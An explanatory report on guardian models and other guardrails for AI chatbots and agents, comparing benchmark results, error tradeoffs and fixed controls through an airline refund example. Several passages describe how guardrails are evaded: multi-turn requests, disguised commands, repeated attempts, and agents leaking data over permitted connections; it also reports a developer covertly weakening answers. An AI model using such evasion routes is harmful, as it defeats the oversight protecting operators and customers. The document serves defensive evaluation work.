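Governments could also set the rules directly. The US export controls did so bluntly, by cutting off access without specifying what a classifier should block. Anthropic has since promised US agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that the agencies can test both before a release. It has also promised to share the safeguards it builds in response to significant jailbreaks. The safeguards need testing because an evaluation of the underlying model alone would give the same result for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These commitments are voluntary, though Anthropic argues that strong regulation should eventually impose the rules on all developers of such models.

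### Can a user see or contest a flag?

At first, users of Fable 5 couldn't see all of its safeguards. The model's system card, a 319-page document about safety, disclosed that Anthropic would weaken answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

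That is a tiny share, but the rule angered even researchers who usually side with the company. Users couldn't contest a decision they didn't know about. A researcher comparing models might also have recorded the weakened answers as the best that Fable 5 could do. Critics suspected commercial motives because the rule limited work on competing models. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for the work it was restricting for others.

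Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch and apologised, but it kept the restriction itself. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company cited its terms of service, which forbid using Claude to build competing systems, and the need to protect the American lead in chips and the software that runs them.

Anthropic had an understandable reason for hiding the safeguard. In a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic explains that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one, it says, can be narrower and cause very few false positives. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives once the safeguard was visible. People whose harmless requests now get flagged are worse off because of the change, but they can at least tell that it happened and complain.

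The notices that users and developers now get don't identify the words that caused the flag. From a category such as "bio", Patro could have learned which classifier flagged his program, but not what to change. More detail would help honest users, but it would also help attackers learn what the classifiers will and won't flag.

There are few ways to contest a flag. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* suggests editing the message and trying again, or reporting the problem with a feedback button. It presents these reports as a way to improve the safeguards and doesn't promise a decision on the individual request. Developers have a slightly better option if the system keeps refusing a reworded request because it seems to ask for the model's internal reasoning. In that case, Anthropic tells them to contact support and include the request's ID.

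Organisations that prove who they are through Anthropic's verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences get looser safeguards for their field. Verification supplies some of the context that the text of a request lacks, but it would help a drug company much more than a curious student. Anthropic is also considering "account trust signals" as it refines the safeguards for its Opus models. Its help page doesn't list these signals, so a user whose request is flagged can't tell from it whether the account's history played a part.

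The arrangement has continued with newer models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from November 2026, still describes automatic routing to less capable models for many biology and cybersecurity queries, and invites affected teams to apply for verification. Since June, Anthropic has required customers to let it keep all traffic to models of this class for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false positives. The page also describes a planned system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, that would instead run the automated monitoring on records kept in the customer's own infrastructure. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with no retention at all, so Anthropic has no stored record of their traffic to search for attacks spread over many requests.

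## How often are guardian models right?

Most of a guardian model's flags can be wrong even if it classifies almost every message correctly, as in the earlier example with 10,000 answers. This gets worse as violations become rarer. Suppose a chatbot's users send a million messages, and 100 of them break the policy. A guardian model with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is better than most published results, catches 95 of the violations. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless messages, or about 1,000. Only 95 of its roughly 1,095 flags are correct, a precision of about 9%.

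If v is the share of messages that break the policy, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = r × v / (r × v + f × (1 − v))

For half the flags to be correct in this example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or roughly one harmless message in 10,000.

These invented figures show how moving the threshold might change the two errors for the same million messages:

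| Threshold | Violations caught | Violations missed | Harmless messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 20 | 100 | 44% |
| Middle | 95 | 5 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Low | 99 | 1 | 10,000 | 1% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 15 more violations and adds 900 false alarms. Lowering it from middle to low catches only 4 more violations and adds 9,000 false alarms. The low threshold might still suit the first stage of a cascade.

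A guardian model's published score depends partly on the threshold used. In *GuardNet* (2026), changing only the threshold raised one detector's F1 from 0.77 to 0.92. The test had just 50 items, so chance results on a few of them could account for much of that gain.

F1 also depends on the share of violations in the test. With the same recall and false positive rate, the guardian model in the example would have an F1 of 97% on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, but 16% on the million messages.

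### Similar averages, different mistakes

*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* compares its own model, GuardAdvisor, with four other guardian models and two general-purpose models on 3,063 harmful prompts and 5,711 harmless ones. The figures show the percentage of prompts each model judged correctly.

| Model | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.1 | 96.1 | 76.6 |
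| Llama Guard 4 | 64.4 | 94.2 | 79.3 |
| WildGuard | 91.7 | 89.1 | 90.4 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 92.1 | 89.1 | 90.6 |
| GuardAdvisor | 95.1 | 86.0 | 90.5 |
| GPT-4o | 95.4 | 87.4 | 91.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.3 | 80.1 | 88.2 |

Granite Guardian and GuardAdvisor have almost the same average, but GuardAdvisor misses more harmful prompts (14% against 11%) and wrongly flags fewer harmless ones (5% against 8%). Granite Guardian might suit a children's homework app better, and GuardAdvisor a tool for crime novelists.

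Llama Guard 3 is much stricter than either. If these rates held for the million messages, it would catch seven more violations than Granite Guardian and wrongly flag about 350,000 more harmless messages. Real false-flag rates should be lower, because many of the test's harmless prompts come from safety datasets and ordinary messages are easier to judge. But the tradeoff would still be bad for most chatbots.

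Some of Llama Guard 3's errors may also come from differences in policy. It applies its own list of 14 hazards, while the test's labels come from about a dozen datasets that define harm differently. A prompt can therefore break Llama Guard's rules and still count as harmless in the test.

The scoring adds more uncertainty. A language model judged each output against the correct label and a reference explanation. It marked an output as correct only if the label matched and the guardian's explanation agreed with its own label. Llama Guard writes no explanation, so it isn't clear how the second check applied to it. Comparing the yes-or-no labels directly would have been more reliable than using an AI judge.

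Three of the models also had some advantage. GuardAdvisor was trained on other parts of several datasets in the test. About 30% of the harmless prompts come from WildGuardTest, which WildGuard's developers released alongside their model. Two of the paper's nine authors work at IBM Research or the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, and IBM makes Granite Guardian. These advantages could easily explain differences of one or two points, but could not plausibly explain a gap of 35 points on harmless prompts.

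GuardAdvisor's training shows how much the balance between the two errors depends on the developer's choices. After supervised fine-tuning alone, it judged 69.0% of harmless prompts and 97.8% of harmful ones correctly, which is close to Llama Guard's pattern. Reinforcement learning with seven unfamiliar datasets changed these figures to 87.5% and 84.3%. This mostly traded one error for the other, since the average rose by only 2.5 points. Balancing the categories in the training data, the last step, improved both figures, to 95.1% and 86.0%. More supervised data, by contrast, made the model stricter and left the average almost unchanged.

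### Safety, usefulness and delay

Wang and colleagues measured how often guardrails wrongly flag harmless requests. They tested 13 configurations, some of which were the same guardrail set to read either prompts or answers. The tests used 805 normal instructions and 1,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful. Refusing such harmful-sounding prompts is called over-refusal. One configuration of SelfDefend, which asks a language model to look for harm in the prompt, flagged 22.1% of these prompts. No configuration flagged more than 8.3% of the normal instructions.

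GuardReasoner gave the best protection when it read prompts, but it also had one of the longest delays, used the most memory and flagged more harmless prompts than most. No configuration did best on every measure.

Wang and colleagues also combined five equally weighted measures into a single ranking. Two measured security, and the others measured delay, memory and false positives. Prompt Guard, a small classifier, came first, although it let through more than half of the attacks. GuardReasoner came last when it read prompts. Averaging only the two security measures would move GuardReasoner up to third and Prompt Guard down to ninth. The separate measures are more useful to a buyer, because few buyers care equally about memory and missed attacks.

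People can deliberately evade guardian models and get through harmful requests that the models would otherwise catch. In Wang and colleagues' tests, conversations that built up to a harmful request over several messages got past most of the guardrails.

In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) tested commercial services, open models and general-purpose language models given moderation instructions. All five researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails and included its own products in the comparison. They report that one of Enkrypt's products strikes "a favorable balance" between accuracy and speed, so their results for other companies' models are safer to rely on.

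They give F1 scores for harmless and harmful datasets separately. If a dataset contains only harmless prompts, every prompt that passes is a correct decision, and the score depends only on the share s that passes:

F1 = 2s / (1 + s)

The F1 formula makes guardian models with high scores look more accurate than they are. A guardian model with an F1 of 0.82, for example, blocked about 30% of the harmless prompts.

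Gemini 2.0 Flash is the clearest example of the tradeoff between catching attacks and allowing harmless prompts. With simple instructions, it scored 0.963 on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. When Kumar and colleagues told it to reason step by step, its scores rose on all five sets of attacks, but its PHTest score fell to 0.821. By the formula, it went from blocking about 7% of those harmless prompts to blocking about 30%. Its average time per harmless prompt also rose from 0.6 to 1.8 seconds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about 8 seconds with reasoning.

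Microsoft's Azure service had a perfect score on three of the five harmless datasets, but a guardian model that never flags anything would too. Azure scored 0.010 on one of the harmful datasets, so it flagged almost nothing there either.

The same tests include a version of Llama Guard, which scored 0.971 on PHTest. That implies it blocked about 6% of the prompts, whereas Llama Guard 3 got 43% of harmless prompts wrong in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*. The prompts were different, and the versions may have been too, but the gap is a good reason not to treat either figure as the model's general error rate.

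A developer who has only adjusted the threshold may be able to reduce both missed harm and false alarms by changing to a better guardian model. GPT-4o beat GuardAdvisor on both harmless and harmful prompts, and the last step in GuardAdvisor's training improved its results on both. Kumar and colleagues argue that any attempt to reduce missed harm will "necessarily" make a guardrail less useful or slower. Their results support this for a single model with different instructions, and roughly the same thing happens when a developer moves a threshold, but the claim doesn't hold between models or versions.

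### Finance, medicine and law

General guardian models can miss harm in specialised language. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt asking for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in the value assigned to an asset to allow for risk, so the user is asking how to hide risk. A guardian model that doesn't recognise the term could easily pass the prompt.

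Choi and colleagues collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless prompts around them. Three language models from different companies labelled each prompt, and the team kept only those that at least two models put in the same category. The test set has 2,275 examples from finance, medicine and law. This table gives F1 scores on it, with each model's average on six public sets of prompts for comparison.

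| Model or service | Specialist prompts | Specialist answers | Public sets of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 93.3 | 92.7 | 85.7 |
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 77.4 | 84.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.1 | 84.2 | 78.9 |
| ShieldGemma | 17.3 | 9.3 | 68.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.5 | 0.6 | 36.7 |

OpenAI's service probably scored near zero more because of its policy than its vocabulary. The policy covers harms such as hate and harassment, and a question about hiding financial risk contains neither.

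ExpGuard's lead also calls for some caution, because Choi and colleagues built both the model and the test with the same method. When they removed the specialist examples from its training data, its score on specialist prompts fell from 93.3 to 85.3, less than a point above WildGuard's. Nearly all of its advantage on prompts therefore came from training on material like the test's. Removing those examples made little difference to its score on answers, which was still 92.0.

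The paper calls the test "expert-annotated", but experts checked only the financial part. These experts were several of the paper's authors, who have worked in banking. They agreed closely with the automatic labels, with a kappa of 0.89 for prompts. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.) The medical and legal labels rest on the assumption that the three language models know those fields equally well.

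A good general score is weak evidence that a guardian model will work well on specialist material, which matters for a bank or a hospital. ShieldGemma scored ten points below Llama Guard 3 on the public test sets and more than fifty points below it on the specialist prompts.

### Other languages

Most tests of guardian models are in English. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested eight guardian models built by others, in English and ten African languages. They started with questions on subjects such as health, law and religion, which 155 professionals in six African countries had written to provoke bad answers. GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for each question. Two other language models then wrote conversations in which a chatbot followed or broke the rules, and Google Translate produced the African-language versions.

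The guardian models judged the conversations in three settings. The table gives F1 scores for six of them.

| Guardian model | Everything in English | African-language conversation, English rules | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3Guard | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| DynaGuard | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
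| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |

Every model except PolyGuard did worse outside English. The low English scores of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard are to be expected, because these models apply fixed lists of harms and the test uses other rules. The change from one column to the next measures how language affects them better than the scores themselves do.

The better language for the rules varied by model. Both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard did better with English rules, while DynaGuard did better with translated ones. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard, with 120 billion parameters, lost 43 points when everything was in an African language, more than the 19 points lost by the version with 20 billion. An airline with Swahili-speaking customers would have to test its refund policy in both English and Swahili.

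Some of the decline may come from bad translations. Abdullahi and colleagues discarded pairs that scored low on an automatic quality check, and dropped Tumbuka because almost none of its translations were usable. But native speakers checked only 20 examples in each of four languages. The conversations are also synthetic and seem to have been easy in English, where even an ordinary Qwen model with 8 billion parameters scored 98.0.

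*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reviews earlier tests, which also found weaker safety outside English. It hypothesises that a model's general weakness in a language explains only part of this. Particular prompts may get through in one language and not in another, even when the model handles both fairly well. If so, the airline couldn't tell from a guardian model's average score in Swahili whether the model can recognise a refund promise in that language.

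Translating a test also leaves its policy unchanged, although laws and customs differ. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote the *BabelSafe* test directly in each language and took its rules from 17 regulatory sources. French and Canadian French, for example, have separate rules. Ten native speakers judged each item in a sample, and on average they agreed with the official labels 81.6% of the time. Some disagreement is natural because many items are deliberately borderline, but with this much, a guardian model's last few points of accuracy mean very little.

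### Long conversations

A harmful request can build up over many messages, and a guardian model that reads only the latest one may miss it. A model that reads the whole conversation can miss it too. *Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) tested three guardian models after further training each on the same 779 long conversations, half of them harmful. On a separate set of 2,037 harmful conversations, Nemotron Safety Guard caught 99.0%, Llama Guard 3 caught 75.1% and Qwen3Guard caught 54.9%. Llama Guard 3's result varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points.

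Kim then trained the same models on only the user's messages from each conversation, formatted as a list, which cut the text by about 94%. Qwen3Guard's recall rose to 93.8% with one style of list but fell to about 30% with the other two. Llama Guard 3 did badly with all three. Such large differences in recall from a change of formatting suggest that these models had learned something about the layout as well as the content.

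These figures measure only recall, and a guardian model that flagged every conversation would get 100%. Nemotron's 99.0% therefore doesn't show whether it is excellent or raises many false alarms. The shortened format would also be useless to the airline, because it leaves out the chatbot's answers, which contain the false promises.

### How far to trust the score

A guardian model's score is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts N verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, with more weight on the fuller bins:

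error = sum over bins of (verdicts in bin / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

If a bin's average confidence is 90% and 84% of its verdicts are right, its gap is 6 points.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two guardian models for text and images. One writes only a label and had a calibration error of 4.3%. Rescaling all its scores by one factor reduced the error to 1.5%. The other model reasons before it answers, and 99.8% of its scores were at or very near 0 or 1.

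With nearly all scores at the extremes, the developer has almost no room to move the threshold. When the false positive rate had to stay at 1%, the reasoning model kept only about a tenth of its recall. Even 1% would be a lenient limit for the million messages, where it would mean about 10,000 false alarms. For a product that can tolerate few false alarms, this loss of recall may be a more serious drawback of reasoning than the delay.

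Good calibration on a test doesn't carry over to live traffic where violations are much rarer. Suppose half of the test messages are harmful and a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of harm, or odds of 4 to 1. If only one live message in 10,000 is harmful, the odds for the same score fall to 4 to 9,999, a chance of about 0.04%. This assumes that harmful and harmless messages each get the same spread of scores as in the test. An employee who takes a score of 0.8 to mean that a customer's message is probably harmful will almost always be wrong.

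Thresholds also work poorly on text unlike the text they were set on. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) studies guardrails for AI agents that flag text for its similarity to other text. These aren't guardian models, but developers set their thresholds in the same way. One threshold produced no false alarms on 192 harmless replies. After the wording of the tasks and the format of the documents changed, it flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of another's. This is very unlikely to be chance, because a threshold with a true false-alarm rate of 7.8% would almost always flag at least one of 192 harmless replies.

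*Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests detectors that read a model's internal activations. It sets thresholds in two ways, using either 200 curated prompts or prompts from real users, and then measures the false positive rate on separate prompts. The airline should likewise set its threshold on some of its customers' messages and measure the false positive rate on others, then repeat the test when it adds a product or a kind of fare.

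### Why benchmark scores transfer poorly

Every benchmark's labels follow a policy that may differ from the buyer's. In *ExpGuard*, a question about how to make a risk-free profit by betting on the same event with several bookmakers is labeled harmful. According to its explanation, this isn't always illegal, though many betting sites forbid it. A guardian model for a bookmaker should probably flag the question, but one for a general chatbot could reasonably let it pass.

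Labels can also be wrong by the benchmark's own standard. The manual audit in *Beyond AUROC* found that the labels in two popular benchmarks, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, "did not reliably track actionable harm". *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that a public benchmark labelled harmless text as harmful so often that it exaggerated how many violations the new guardian model missed. HaloGuard's developers had an interest in that conclusion, but mislabelling does have this effect. If 5% of the examples labelled harmful are actually harmless, a perfect guardian model will appear to miss 5% of violations.

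Guardian models tend to do well on tests made by their own developers. In Choi and colleagues' results, BeaverDam had the highest F1 of any model (89.9) on BeaverTails, a dataset from BeaverDam's developers, but scored 58.4 on HarmBench. OpenAI's Moderation API scored 79.0 on OpenAI's own test set and between 9.6 and 57.6 on the five other sets of prompts. This can happen without cheating, because a team that writes both the training data and the test will use the same idea of harm in both.

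Test questions can also leak into training data. Public benchmarks are on the internet, where developers gather text, and new datasets often borrow from old ones. A leak may explain why the guardian model mentioned earlier did far worse on new prompts than on public ones. New, unpublished questions are the best protection, and the airline can write its own.

Most benchmarks also contain far more harm than real traffic does. In Choi and colleagues' tests on prompts, Llama Guard 3's F1 ranged from 98.9 on HarmBench to 53.7 on ToxicChat, which contains real users' messages to a chatbot. HarmBench's prompts are requests for harmful behaviour, so a model that flags everything would do very well on it. In the version of ToxicChat that *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* used, only 14% of the messages were toxic, so false alarms can lower F1 a lot. Only 0.01% of the million messages at the start of this section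 were harmful, so false alarms would lower F1 far more there.

Low false positive rates are also hard to measure with a small test. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports a rate of 0.42%, based on one error in 238 harmless prompts. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01% to 2.3%, which would mean between about 100 and 23,000 false alarms in a million harmless messages. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need to run about 3,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm.

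Live traffic contains plenty of harmless messages, so it is good for measuring false alarms. For example, Anthropic's final system flagged 0.05% of production queries, which means its false positive rate can't have been much higher than that. Reviewers can estimate precision by reading a sample of the flags.

Recall is much harder to measure. In the example with a million messages, the guardian model missed five violations and passed about 999,000 messages, so a reviewer would have to read some 200,000 passed messages to find one miss. Starting with the messages that scored just below the threshold would be quicker, but the reviewer would overlook violations that scored far below it. The airline could instead mix known violations into a test and count how many the guardian model passes, but this would measure recall only for the kinds of false promise that someone at the airline thought to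 write.

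## What can other guardrails do that a guardian model cannot?

Suppose the airline gives its chatbot a tool that issues refunds. A guardian model estimates whether a command breaks the policy, so it will miss some bad commands, and if it misses a bad refund command, the money leaves the airline's account. Other guardrails can prevent some of these losses without judging any text. For example, permissions limit what the chatbot's account can do. If the account has no right to change bank details, no message from a customer can get the chatbot to change them.

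Turing Post says that "A model score cannot enforce authorization" and recommends keeping identity checks, minimal permissions, isolated environments, rate limits and logs outside the model. This table shows what each kind of guardrail could do for the airline.

| Guardrail | What it could do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Block a second refund on the same booking | Recognise a promise in new words |
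| Format check | Reject a refund command with no booking number | Tell whether it is the right booking |
| Permission | Keep the chatbot from changing bank details | Prevent misuse of the tools it does have |
| Spending limit | Stop any refund above 500 dollars | Notice a wrong refund of 420 dollars |
| Isolated environment | Keep code that the chatbot runs away from the payroll system | Stop data from leaving over a connection the chatbot needs |
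| Human approval | Have an employee look up the booking | Keep up with thousands of requests |
| Log | Show later which refunds went out and why | Stop anything at the time |

Permissions can be narrow and short-lived. IBM (2026) announced that its HashiCorp Vault software would give AI agents temporary credentials that cover only what each agent needs. The airline could issue a credential that works for one booking and expires when the chat ends. An attacker who took complete control of the chatbot could then refund only that booking.

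### One refund request, three errors

Suppose the guardian model reads the conversation, the refund policy and each refund command before the tool runs. The tool rejects amounts above $500, and an employee must approve anything above $200. A customer writes that the airline cancelled her flight and asks for her $420 back.

The chatbot proposes paying her 470 dollars, the fare plus 50 for the inconvenience. The guardian model flags this because the policy doesn't provide for compensation, but the cap would have allowed it.

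The chatbot tries again but types an extra zero, which makes the refund 4,200 dollars. This time the guardian model passes the command, because the reason for the refund looks valid and the model does not catch the wrong amount, but the cap stops the refund.

On the next attempt, the chatbot gets the amount right. The command passes the guardian model and the cap, and goes to an employee. She opens the booking and finds that the flight left on time and the customer missed it, so she declines the refund. The guardian model's only evidence that the flight was cancelled was the customer's claim.

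The employee would probably have caught all three errors, but reviewing 300 refunds a day at two minutes each would take her ten hours. The airline could also build her check into the tool. The refund policy depends only on when the customer booked and whether the airline cancelled the flight, and the booking system records both. The tool can look these up, and take the refund amount from the booking instead of from the chatbot. If the records are correct, this fixed rule applies the policy exactly, so it works better than any guardian model for refund commands.

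### What a fixed rule can't judge

The improved tool cannot stop the chatbot from making promises. The chatbot can still write "Fly tonight, and we should be able to look at the fare when you're back" without issuing a refund command, so the tool has nothing to check until the customer returns and asks for the money.

The airline could extend its keyword filter from "refund" to phrases such as "look at the fare", but the filter would then also match the correct answer "We won't be able to look at the fare when you're back". Other promises contain no suspicious words. If a customer asks "So I'll get my money back?" and the chatbot replies "Yes, that's right", the reply is a promise only because of the question. A list of words or text patterns can't reliably determine whether a sentence promises a refund, because that takes a person or a model that can interpret the conversation.

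### When the output is an action

The effect of a command can depend on facts that aren't in its wording. "Cancel booking K7" is harmless in a test copy of the booking system, but in the live system a customer could lose their seat on a full flight. A guardian model therefore needs to know which system the command will reach and whether anyone can undo it.

A small change to a command can also make it far more dangerous. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of a command that deletes a folder and everything in it. Programmers routinely use it to remove downloaded code libraries from a project, but with a single slash as its target, the same command tries to erase everything on the machine.

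Harm can also build up over several permitted steps. Suppose a thief logs in with a customer's password and has the chatbot look up a booking, change the contact email and send a refund voucher to the new address. Customers do each of these things every day, so a guardian model that reads one command at a time may pass all three. Catching the thief requires a check that takes the earlier steps into account. Repeating one permitted action can also do damage. Nine refunds of 470 dollars each stay under the cap but add up to 4,230 dollars. A daily limit on total refunds would stop this.

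### AgentTrust: mostly rules, with an optional model

AgentTrust, which Yang released in May 2026, checks each action before an agent carries it out. It returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. An action marked "warn" still goes ahead, while one marked "review" goes to a person or a further check.

The software checks commands mainly with fixed rules. It first rewrites disguised commands in plain form, such as those an attacker has split into pieces or spelled in character codes. It then compares the result with 42 risk patterns and 170 policy rules. A language model can also check the command, and only this optional part is a guardian model.

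Yang tested the system on 630 actions, of which 188 were safe, 98 called for a warning and 344 were dangerous. The language model was DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model given short instructions. In the combined version, a "block" from the rules was final. Otherwise, the model also judged the action, and the system used the stricter verdict.

| Check | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions not allowed | Correct verdicts | Median time |
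|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 6.4% | 2.1% | 95.4% | 2 ms |
| Language model | 1.7% | 3.2% | 85.1% | 1.3 s |
| Both | 0.3% | 4.8% | 90.5% | 9 ms |

The median for the combined version is low because the rules alone settled more than half of the cases. The language model took about 1.6 seconds on average when it ran.

Adding the language model to the rules cut missed dangerous actions from 22 to 1 and raised false alarms on safe actions from 4 to 9, but the share of correct verdicts fell. Yang attributes the drop to safe actions outnumbering dangerous ones, but in this test they don't. By elimination, at least 26 of the lost verdicts must be on actions that called for a warning, and the most likely error is an unnecessary block. Accuracy counts an unnecessary block the same as a missed attack, so it's a poor basis for choosing between the versions.

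The comparison also gives the rules an advantage, because Yang wrote both the rules and the test, added rules when the test exposed gaps, and kept those cases in the score. (Another table in the paper gives 96.7% for the same test.) DeepSeek-V3 had no such help and still missed far fewer dangerous actions than the rules did, which contradicts the paper's claim that AgentTrust's rules did better on every measure.

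Writing good rules takes a lot of work. A simple list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 85% of the dangerous actions. The miss rate of AgentTrust's rules rose by 9 percentage points when Yang turned off the step that rewrites disguised commands. By default, AgentTrust allows any action that matches no rule or risk pattern, so an action nobody anticipated goes ahead. A permission can instead forbid everything that the airline hasn't listed.

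AgentTrust also looks for seven dangerous sequences of actions, such as reading a sensitive file, encoding it and sending it to an outside address. It searches an agent's history for the steps in order and raises an alert when enough of them match. Turning this feature off changed none of the results, because every test case was a single action. Yang's tests therefore don't show whether it would catch the thief with the voucher.

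### Safety Sentry: execute, ask or refuse

*Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) argues that labelling actions only "safe" or "unsafe" is too crude, because many actions are acceptable only if the user wants them. Its guardian model chooses whether to execute an action, ask the user or refuse. It reads the task, the earlier steps, the proposed action and sometimes notes on the user's preferences.

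Some of its categories suit the airline well. It should execute a search or a small, contained change. It should ask about a payment with no amount, a large payment even when someone has authorised it, or a name that matches two bookings. It should refuse to leak internal data or cancel signed financial records.

The model produces a probability for each choice. If "refuse" is the likeliest, it refuses. Otherwise it compares the other two:

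q = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask))

The model executes the action if q reaches a threshold and asks first if it doesn't. Suppose the probabilities for a refund are 0.55 for "execute", 0.35 for "ask" and 0.10 for "refuse", so q is 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.35), or about 0.61. The model issues the refund at a threshold of 0.5 but asks first at 0.68. A developer can so change how often the model asks without weakening its refusals. In the tests, the threshold that best balanced the two errors was 0.38 for a support-ticket system and 0.78 for a password manager.

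To get training data, Chen and colleagues had an agent carry out tasks in nine real business applications filled with invented data. Two language models labelled each step, and the researchers settled disagreements. The team kept the email application for a separate test, added examples from five public benchmarks and trained a version of Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters.

On 1,436 test actions, Safety Sentry made the right choice 91.0% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the other models, did so 72.7% of the time. Safety Sentry asked unnecessarily about 5.1% of the actions it should have executed, and executed 5.0% of those it should have asked about. It refused 92.7% of the actions it should have refused.

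The other models had no training on these categories, and Qwen3.5 itself scored only 52.0% before training, so much of the lead comes from training on this task. On the email application, Safety Sentry scored 85.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.8%, a difference of only nine actions out of 198. The 5.0% figure may also be too favorable. When the team retrained the model for a side experiment, the new copy executed 16.0% of the actions it should have asked about.

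Chen and colleagues want guardian models to send fewer confirmation requests because people who see too many start approving them without reading. Earlier research on automation supports this concern. However, no people answered the requests in the tests, so the tests don't show whether fewer requests lead to more careful answers.

The airline would also have to send the question to an employee, because Safety Sentry is designed to ask the user, and a customer will confirm her own refund. Notes on user preferences raise a similar problem, since a customer's standing approval shouldn't authorise payments from the airline. The check added 1.57 seconds per step to the agent's own 3.75 seconds, which seems acceptable before a payment.

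### Granite Guardian's check on tool calls

Granite Guardian 4.1 checks something narrower. According to IBM Research's model card, it looks for commands that don't fit the tool's definition or the user's request. Its balanced accuracy on the FC Reward Bench benchmark was 0.79 without reasoning and 0.78 with it. Version 3.3 scored 0.74, according to the Ollama page.

That is too low for the check to block commands on its own. If 1% of the chatbot's commands are faulty, and the check correctly judges 79% of the faulty commands and 79% of the correct ones, fewer than 4% of the commands it flags will be faulty. IBM Research suggests using the model for monitoring and spot checks, which suit this level of accuracy better.

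A format check can catch many of the same errors as a guardian model. It compares a command with the tool's definition, so it always detects a missing booking number or a parameter that doesn't exist. The guardian model is more useful for well-formed commands that don't match the request, such as when a customer asks to cancel her return flight and the chatbot cancels the outbound one.

A command can also pass both checks and still break the refund policy. If a customer asks for 420 dollars she isn't owed and the chatbot pays her that amount, the command fits the tool and the request. To catch this error, the airline needs a custom criterion in the guardian model or, better, the booking lookup in the tool.

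### Could fixed controls replace the guardian model?

Other guardrails, such as a limit on payments, could largely replace a guardian model for the refund tool. The reason to keep the guardian model is to check the chatbot's other output. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal awarded damages over what the chatbot had written, which a limit on payments would not have changed.

The airline could restrict the chatbot to answers that employees wrote in advance. It would then have little need for a guardian model to check the wording, but the chatbot could no longer answer unusual questions in its own words. Employees would also have to anticipate situations like that of the customer whose father has died and who flies tonight, and write answers for them.

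Fixed controls also allow some misuse of permitted tools. A chatbot with permission to email customers could send one customer another's itinerary. Yang gives a similar example of an agent in an isolated environment leaking a customer database over a connection it is allowed to use. A fixed rule could block some such messages, but a guardian model has a better chance of recognising private information in a form that nobody anticipated. Yang's results support using both, since adding a language model removed nearly all misses in a test that favoured the rules.

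### Could a good guardian model replace fixed controls?

Even a very accurate guardian model gives an attacker repeated chances. Suppose it catches 95% of fraudulent refund commands and its errors are independent. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A daily limit of 20,000 dollars caps each day's loss even if the guardian model passes every command. A guardian model sets no such cap, and an attacker who finds wording that reliably gets past it can keep using that wording. A login can also establish who is typing, which a guardian model can't do from a message.

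Fixed controls have false positives too. If the airline cancels the flight of a family of four who paid 1,680 dollars, the 500-dollar cap blocks a refund the airline owes them. But the cap stops every refund above 500 dollars, so the airline can predict this error and send those cases to an employee instead of refusing them.

The developers of these systems present them as a supplement to other controls. Chen and colleagues describe Safety Sentry as one layer among several. Yang advises keeping isolated environments, minimal permissions, logs and human review of irreversible actions.

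The airline should also enforce its limits where the chatbot can't get around them. AgentTrust runs inside the same program as the agent, and Yang acknowledges that a malicious program could choose not to call it. A spending limit in the payment system still applies if an attacker takes over the chatbot's software, because every refund has to go through that system.
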